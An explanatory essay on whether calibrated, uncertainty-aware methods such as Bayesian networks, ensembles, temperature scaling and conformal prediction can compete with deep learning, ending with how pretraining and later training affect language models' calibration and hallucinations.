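# Can calibrated, uncertainty-aware learning compete with deep learning in practice?

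## What calibration and uncertainty mean, and what would count as competing

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It underlies most current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and generating text. A trained network often returns its answer with a number that looks like a probability. Uncertainty-aware learning refers to methods meant to make that number trustworthy. Predictions marked 90% should be right about nine times in ten, and the number should fall when an input is unlike the training data. The best-known approach is Bayesian machine learning, which keeps a probability distribution over many possible models instead of the single model that ordinary training produces.

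*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of why calibration matters in practice. If a self-driving car's detection network cannot confidently tell whether there is an obstacle ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors, and if an automated diagnosis has low confidence, it should go to a doctor. Both arrangements work only if the network's confidence is low when it is wrong, and often it isn't. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

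### One set of weights, or many

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of numbers, the weights, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training looks for weights that make the loss small, the loss being a penalty for the distance between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the basic step as

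w ← w − η ∇R(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, R(w) for the average loss on the training data, ∇R(w) for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. The algorithm starts from random weights and takes many such steps downhill. In a classifier, a final softmax operation turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest of these usually serves as the confidence. The result is an ordinary network with one weight setting, ŵ, and its predictions are based only on that setting, not on others that also fit the data.

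Bayesian learning does take account of them, by way of Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), is the probability given to a weight setting w before seeing the training data, D. The likelihood, p(D | w), is how probable the observed data would be if that setting were right. The evidence, p(D), is the likelihood averaged over all settings under the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior, p(w | D), is the probability of each setting after updating on the data. *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 25 researchers in favour of Bayesian deep learning, starts from the same formula.

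A posterior over weights is of little use by itself, since users want predictions. For a new input x and a possible answer y, the Bayesian prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the posterior predictive. p(y | x, w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to answer y, and the integral averages it over all weight settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose there were only three settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their predicted probabilities of a tumour in a certain scan were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The posterior predictive would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. An ordinary network that kept only the most probable setting would output 0.9.

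Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude approximation to this average that puts all the posterior probability on ŵ. The average and the single network predict nearly the same thing if the data narrowly constrain the weights, or if all the plausible settings make the same predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that neither condition usually holds for modern networks, because many different settings perform well on the data but disagree on new inputs.

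They also point out that the integral is uncontroversial because it just applies the sum and product rules of probability. The difficulty is computing it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) write in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the posterior is intractable for all but the simplest networks. So in practice, ordinary networks compete with approximations to Bayesian learning, and a poor result may be due to the approximation.

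Another limit, which better computation would not remove, is that Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the hypotheses under consideration. If the data follow a curve but the model can represent only straight lines, it will settle on a wrong line, and more data will concentrate more probability on that line. This is called misspecification, meaning that none of the hypotheses considered is the true one.

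### Calibration and how people measure it

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. This version concerns the top answer only. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, work with a stricter one that covers the whole list of class probabilities: among all inputs that receive a given list, each class has to turn up as often as the list states.

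No finite test can check the formula directly, since confidence varies continuously and a network may hardly ever output exactly the same value twice. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into M bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

with n the number of predictions, |Bₘ| the number that fall into bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence.

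Take 1,000 predictions. A network makes 600 of them at 90% confidence and gets 80% of these right. It makes the other 400 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The 90% bin has a gap of 0.10 and holds six tenths of the predictions, while the 60% bin has no gap, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06

All of the error is in the confident predictions, which people are most likely to act on, but the figure of 0.06 doesn't show this. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.10 here.

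ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a limitation that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. Suppose the 60% predictions in the example were instead right 75% of the time. With ten bins of equal width, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, and ECE is 0.12. With two bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 78%, so the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out and ECE is zero.

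### Calibrated and useless

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasts taken from the historical record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely. Similarly, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies can reach an ECE of zero (*JUCAL*, 2026).

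Proper scoring rules close the loophole. A scoring rule attaches a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known (some authors use rewards, which only flips the sign). The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting their true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Two such rules, both from the 1950s, dominate in machine learning:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

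Brier score = (1/N) Σₜ (1/K) Σₖ (qₜ(k) − oₜ(k))²

N is the number of cases and K is the number of classes. The forecast for case t gives probability qₜ(k) to class k. The class that occurred is yₜ, and oₜ(k) equals 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Log loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to yₜ.

Why honesty pays is quick to show for the Brier score on a yes-or-no question. If the event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

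p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which vanishes when q = p. The remainder is the variability of the event itself.

The average of any proper score over many cases splits into calibration error and refinement (*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification*, 2025). Refinement reflects how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. The constant rain forecast has no calibration error, but its refinement is the worst a calibrated forecast can have.

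The table illustrates the difference using the 1,000 predictions above, of which the network gets 720 right. It scores three sets of confidences for the same answers as forecasts of whether each answer is right. Lower is better in every column.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network as it stands: 90% and 60% | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| Always 72%, the overall share of right answers | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 |
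| Network after correction: 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 |

ECE is the same for the constant 72% forecast and the corrected network, but both proper scores rank the corrected network first. The uncorrected network beats the constant forecast on the Brier score but narrowly loses to it on log loss, because of the 120 wrong answers given at 90% confidence. The log loss is 2.3 for each of these and would be infinite for a wrong answer given at 100%, while the Brier score is bounded. Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing the log loss by that of the constant forecast. A ratio above 1 means the system does worse than one that ignores its input, and its owner should either discard it or correct its probabilities. Here the ratio is 1.005 before correction and 0.96 after.

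Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration measures should be used only to diagnose a system during development, not to judge a finished one. They seem to be right about choosing between two systems. If one has the lower calibration error and the other the lower error rate, we need a proper score to decide which to use. The claim is less convincing for people who cannot alter the system they work with. If they learn that its 90% predictions are right only 80% of the time, they can correct for this in their heads.

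### Where the uncertainty comes from

Two forecasts of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, so that uncertainty is epistemic, the kind that more data or a better model could remove. The coin toss involves aleatoric uncertainty, which further study cannot remove because the outcome varies even when the inputs are known.

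Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric may not affect the best answer when a system must respond immediately, but it matters when the system can wait, abstain, or ask for more information. A doctor can benefit from ordering another test if the uncertainty is epistemic, but not if it is aleatoric. In the Bayesian approach, epistemic uncertainty appears as spread in the posterior, where plausible weight settings give different predictions for the same input. The distinction between the two kinds depends on the choice of model and input features, and researchers disagree about how well any method can separate them.

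A calibrated model can still have a lot of epistemic uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a language model that predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word) from overall token frequencies alone. This model is fully calibrated, but it uses none of the information that the preceding text gives about the next token.

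All of this becomes harder under distribution shift, when the data a system is used on differ from the data it was trained on. If a classifier developed on scans from one hospital is used at another with different machines and older patients, a calibration check on held-out scans from the first hospital doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated at the second. Ferrer and Ramos report that such mismatches appear to harm calibration more than the ability to tell classes apart. A network could therefore still rank patients sensibly by risk while its percentages become less accurate.

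### Replacing, retraining or adding on

Some uncertainty-aware methods replace deep learning. The main example is the Gaussian process. It places a probability distribution directly over functions from inputs to outputs, so each prediction comes with a variance. Papamarkou and colleagues want Bayesian networks to be used more widely, but they concede that Gaussian processes remain the preferred choice in demanding applications such as scientific discovery.

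Other methods keep the neural network and change how it is trained. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Wilson and Izmailov regard this as a good approximation to the posterior predictive, even though each member is an ordinary network. The common form of variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg note.

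Other methods work on a network that has already been trained. Temperature scaling rescales the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. Papamarkou and colleagues estimate that it adds no computation during training and afterwards requires about as much as a few extra passes through the training data.

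Only methods that replace a neural network, such as Gaussian processes, compete with deep learning, and they do so by predicting better than a network on some task. An add-on keeps the network, so it has to improve the probabilities enough to justify the extra computation. Ensembles and variational networks are themselves deep learning, so they should be compared with other ways of using the same computation.

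### Three tests

The test most familiar to practitioners is accuracy for a given compute budget, where compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and use a model. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one of its members, so comparing it with a single member favours the ensemble. A fair comparison is with one larger network on the same budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make a comparison of this sort for language models, holding the total number of parameters and the size of the dataset fixed, and report that ensembles become competitive with a single larger model as scale increases. They measure performance by log loss, so the result bears on the quality of the probabilities as well as the share of right answers.

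The second test is whether a method yields better probabilities, both on familiar data and under distribution shift. Methods have to be ranked by a proper score, but the score alone doesn't reveal the source of an improvement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process data made of linked points, such as molecules. On classification tasks, ensembles of five raised the likelihood of the test data by less than 1% over a single network, compared with roughly 20% on classic image benchmarks. This small gain might have come from slightly more accurate answers, with no improvement in the uncertainty estimates, and ECE sometimes got worse. The gains were as small or smaller on data chosen to differ from the training set. A fair trial should also compare each method with an ordinary network whose confidence has been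 corrected, since correction alone lowered the log loss in the table from 0.596 to 0.569.

The third test is whether a method produces evidence that a safety assessor can use. Assessors work from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), such an argument is valid under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework that provides argument templates for machine-learning components and a process for generating the evidence.

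A manufacturer might claim that when its pedestrian detector reports 99% confidence in daylight city traffic, it is wrong at most once in a hundred times. To support this claim, the manufacturer would have to count how often the detector is wrong at that confidence in those conditions. An ECE averaged over a benchmark is not enough. Similarly, in an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a patient cares how reliable her own test result is, not how reliable the test is on average.

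In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. An assessor can then measure how often the accepted answers are wrong and how many cases people have to take over. If the example network answers only the cases where it reports 90% confidence, it handles 600 of the 1,000 and errs in 20% of them, compared with 28% when it answers everything. Correcting that reported confidence to 80% changes neither the number of cases it handles nor its error rate, as long as the threshold moves too, but it does change the confidence that the manufacturer can truthfully state in the safety case.

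## Correcting a trained network's confidence: temperature scaling and conformal prediction

A team can correct the confidence of a trained network without retraining it. Temperature scaling makes all of the network's probabilities more or less extreme, and conformal prediction replaces its single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Both need only some labelled examples from outside the training data and very little computation, so they are the natural baseline for a Bayesian method.

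### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every raw score z, or logit, by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0. At T = 1, which is the ordinary softmax, the top class gets a probability of 0.94. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.74, while the other two rise from 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.16 and 0.10. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability, which reaches 0.997 at T = 0.5. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

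Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out examples. Because T is a single number, Guo and colleagues could find it in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

In the example network from the previous section, the 90% predictions were right only 80% of the time, while the 60% predictions needed no correction. If the network was choosing between two classes, the best temperature is about 1.55. This lowers the 90% predictions to 80.4%, but it also lowers the 60% predictions to 56.5%, which is slightly too low. ECE drops from 0.06 to 0.017. Log loss drops from 0.596 to 0.570, so a single temperature achieves nearly all of the possible improvement, since a perfect correction would reach 0.569.

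Some corrections are more flexible than temperature scaling. Platt scaling, for two classes, fits a multiplier and an offset. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from stated to corrected confidence. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a whole matrix, which for 100 classes means fitting about 10,000 numbers. Guo and colleagues tested matrix scaling on a 110-layer network with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced the network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, but matrix scaling raised it to 0.255 because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

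### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017 after finding that the networks of the time were overconfident, typically with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. A much older five-layer network was less accurate than the 110-layer network they tested, but its average confidence matched its accuracy. They could not establish the cause of the overconfidence, but suggested that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the log loss, so its accuracy improved as its probabilities got worse.

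Temperature scaling worked well on the image networks but less consistently on text. It cut the ECE of a 152-layer network from 0.055 to 0.019 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It roughly halved the ECE of a classifier of news articles, to 0.041, but did not improve another text classifier that was already well calibrated.

Accurate networks are not necessarily overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. Two recent families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were accurate and well calibrated compared with earlier networks, even after temperature scaling was applied to all of them. Neither family uses convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier image networks. More data did not explain the difference. One network's ECE after temperature scaling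 was 0.0185 whether its initial training set had 1.3 million or 300 million images.

Minderer and colleagues also tested how much a small difference in calibration matters. They compared two versions of the same design, one with an error rate lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009, letting each abstain on its least confident cases for a fixed penalty. The more accurate version had a lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%. A method that slightly improves calibration but loses accuracy would probably not be worth using in such a system.

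Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer image models and found the opposite fault. All three were underconfident on familiar data, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence scores implied. One, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reversed the order, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. Raw calibration error is therefore a poor guide to which network will give better probabilities after correction.

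These results may not carry over to other kinds of images. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on four medical datasets, regardless of model generation. Correcting the networks' confidence helped as much on photographs of skin lesions as it had on ImageNet, but less on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

Temperature scaling still works when the test data come from the same source as the validation data. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on validation data carries over to test data and tends to lower ECE. It also makes the confidences of different models comparable, so a system can use them to estimate which model is more likely to be right on a given problem.

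### When the data change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a correction fitted on familiar data still works under distribution shift. They trained networks on images, text and records of advertising clicks, fitted the temperature on held-out data from the same source, then altered the test data by increasing amounts. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In the advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones.

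They compared temperature scaling with the raw network and with several methods that average many predictions, including a deep ensemble of ten networks, variational inference, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network for each prediction. The table gives the ECE of three of the methods on altered data. A quarter of the alterations gave an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Altered data | Raw network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
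|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet photographs, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet photographs, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertising clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertising clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on photographs, but less as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10 it removed 61% of the median error but only 38% at the upper quartile. On the advertising data it was worse than no correction. The ensemble did much better than temperature scaling on photographs. On advertising clicks, its ECE was no better than the raw network's, but its median Brier score was 0.366, compared with 0.385 for the raw network and 0.391 for temperature scaling. Because the Brier score is a proper score, the ensemble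 should count as the best method there too.

To check whether the ensemble's lead came only from its extra size, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters. The extra filters did not improve calibration under medium or heavy shift. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

That study used networks of the older, overconfident kind. Temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of newer, underconfident networks when the data shifts. Fitting on familiar data gives such a network a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. Shift then lowers accuracy by more than it lowers confidence. The network's original underconfidence would have offset part of this gap, but temperature scaling has removed it. Hekler and colleagues saw this with the EVA model on distorted ImageNet photographs, where temperature scaling raised ECE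 by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth.

Satellite images give a similar result. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), applying a temperature fitted on clear images changed one model's ECE under moderately heavy cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. However, temperature scaling still improved log loss slightly, even under the heaviest cloud. Ensembles reduced the calibration error somewhat, but it remained large. Replacing the model's final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, which counts in favour of the probabilistic methods.

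Artificial distortions may be a poor stand-in for the changes that occur in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples with different stains. Temperature scaling became much more robust when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out set, about a tenth as many as the ordinary examples. It then did at least as well as a recent method designed for shift, but calibration on familiar data often got worse. The extra images probably push the temperature up, which would explain both effects.

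The best results in that study came from ensembles of three networks pretrained on large general datasets and then fine-tuned for the task. Giving each network its own temperature before averaging worked better under shift, whereas correcting the average afterwards worked better on familiar data. The texture images, which were very useful for single networks, often made ensembles worse. Ensembling and temperature scaling are therefore better combined than treated as alternatives, and researchers who claim that a Bayesian method handles shift should compare it with the combination.

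Another approach is to refit the temperature on the new data, though these usually come without labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) refits it without labels for CLIP and SigLIP, two general models that match images to text and tend to be underconfident. It chooses the temperature that brings their predictions on the new images closest to those of a second model trained for the task. But the second model typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift, so the corrected predictions can be overconfident too.

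### Conformal prediction

Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee, even on familiar data. Conformal prediction offers one, and it holds for any network, however badly calibrated. Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The simplest version has four steps:

1. Hold back n labelled examples from training.
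2. Give each example a score that is high when the network did badly on it. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network gave to the right class.
3. Choose a permitted error rate, α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, return every class whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most q.

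With 99 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, the set contains the first two. If it gives them 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, the set contains only the first.

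The guarantee is that the set C(X) for a new input X contains the true class Y with at least the chosen probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the held-out examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order, a condition called exchangeability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. Suppose we rank the 99 held-out scores together with the score of the new example's true class. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out score, which happens exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability is therefore 90/100. The proof uses the network's probabilities only to rank the examples, so it holds even if those probabilities are wrong.

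### What the guarantee leaves out

The promised 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 500 receive a set of several diagnoses and 500 receive a single diagnosis. The correct diagnosis might be included for 490 of the first group and 410 of the second, which is 900 in all, or 90%. But a hospital that acted automatically on the single diagnoses would be wrong for 18% of those patients. Coverage can also be poor for a rare disease or a small ethnic group even when the average is 90%.

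Ideally the guarantee would hold for each patient given everything in her scan. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. The difficulty is that no held-out example matches her scan exactly, so a guarantee specific to her would require assuming that similar scans behave similarly. Conformal prediction avoids such assumptions.

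The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 examples, the coverage from a given threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999, the standard deviation is about one point. Very low error rates require a lot of data, because the position in step 3 cannot exceed n. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 examples, and one in a million needs at least 999,999. With fewer, the method has to return every class.

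Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. If a new scanner makes the network's errors larger, perhaps only 75% of new scores will fall below the old threshold. Coverage is then 75%, and nothing in the output shows the drop.

As with calibration, a method can also meet the coverage guarantee and still be useless. A program that ignores its input, returning all the classes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage. A comparison of two methods should therefore look at the size of their sets at the same coverage. A better model, Bayesian or otherwise, can justify the extra work by producing smaller sets. Temperature scaling may not reduce their size at all. With two classes and the score above, it doesn't change the ranking of the examples, so the prediction sets are identical at every temperature.

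### Repairs

Several variants partly address these limits. The simplest remedy for uneven coverage is a separate threshold for each group, such as each age band. This restores the guarantee within every group but requires enough held-out examples in each. Adaptive prediction sets instead change the score to the sum of the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. Hard inputs, where the probability is spread over many classes, then tend to get larger sets, and easy inputs smaller ones. This usually makes coverage more even, though the formal guarantee still holds only on average.

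Weighted conformal prediction handles a shift between the held-out data and new data when someone can describe that shift. Suppose that 80 of 100 held-out patients are young and 20 are old, while the new hospital sees equal numbers of each. The method gives each young patient a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, then computes the threshold from the weighted scores. This threshold is less precise because the 100 weighted examples carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

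*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, gives two conditions under which such weighting can work. The relation between inputs and labels must be the same in the held-out set and the new data, and every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the held-out set. A change in the mix of ages may meet both conditions, but a new scanner whose images look like nothing in the held-out set fails the second, because there are no similar examples to weight more heavily.

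When nobody can describe the shift in advance, a system can adjust as it goes. It starts with the target error rate α and updates its working rate αₜ after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% however the data change. This version needs the true answer soon after each prediction, so it suits forecasts of electricity demand better than cancer diagnoses that take months to confirm. It can also miss several times in a row just after a sudden change, as long as larger sets later bring the average error rate back down.

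Risk-controlling versions of conformal prediction replace the count of misses with a loss that reflects the harm, such as the share of a tumour that an outline fails to cover. They choose the threshold so that the average loss on the held-out examples, plus a small safety margin, is no higher than the target. With 99 held-out examples, a target of 10%, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the sets grow, the held-out losses may add up to at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, that permits nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

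A stricter form also guards against an unlucky held-out set. To be 95% sure that the threshold achieves 90% coverage, a developer with 99 held-out examples would have to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which makes the prediction sets larger in every case.

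## How well language models judge their own uncertainty

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction, as described so far, work with a fixed list of possible answers. A language model instead writes free text, and two different outputs can mean the same thing. When a model has had only the first stage of training, its probabilities are largely trustworthy without any correction or Bayesian training. This might be expected, because that stage minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. The probabilities are much less trustworthy in the models that people use, which have had further training.

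### Why next-token training produces calibrated probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each question in some set, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model's expected log loss on whether its top answer is right is 0.696. Lowering every 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training that keeps reducing the loss should make such a simple correction, so little miscalibration of this kind should remain.

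The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models' probabilities on such questions were often calibrated, and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed the same for the base model in 2023.

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the probability of an answer is spread over all its wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, usually with the help of a second language model. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the largest group is right for about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

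Their explanation of why this might hold has three steps, of which they fully prove only the first:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone, such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, make it 60%", would lower its log loss.
2. Pretraining removes any adjustment that the network could easily learn. This is an assumption, with partial support from earlier theory.
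3. The adjustment is easy if the network can predict, before writing the first token, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. Otherwise it cannot tell which first tokens to make more or less likely.

The third step leads to a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The models whose adapters predicted this distribution best were also the best calibrated.

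In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, even though they got far fewer questions right.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The usual reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and only a right answer earns a point. Sampling the two answers in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the first earns 0.6.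 Training therefore pushes the probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the language model Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were trained with log loss. The third was trained further with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. This third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The loss function therefore seems to matter more than instruction-following itself.

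Human ratings can make this worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward model, a network trained to imitate their ratings, learns the same preference.

Step-by-step reasoning also breaks calibration, even in base models, because the model cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. The model is then often underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but might appear in only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples agreed, confidence would be 60% but accuracy would be close to 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems, so a single temperature could not correct both errors.

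### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. In pretraining, they compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. They take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then

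err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining should make small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model that cannot recognise the right date will often generate a wrong one.

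Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen only once approximates the probability that the next one will be new. For facts such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data therefore gives a rough minimum for a calibrated base model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Calibration and honesty are still compatible. δ measures how far the probabilities of the model's texts differ from those of the training text. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact departs from the training text, so its δ is large, but any confidence it states can still be accurate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

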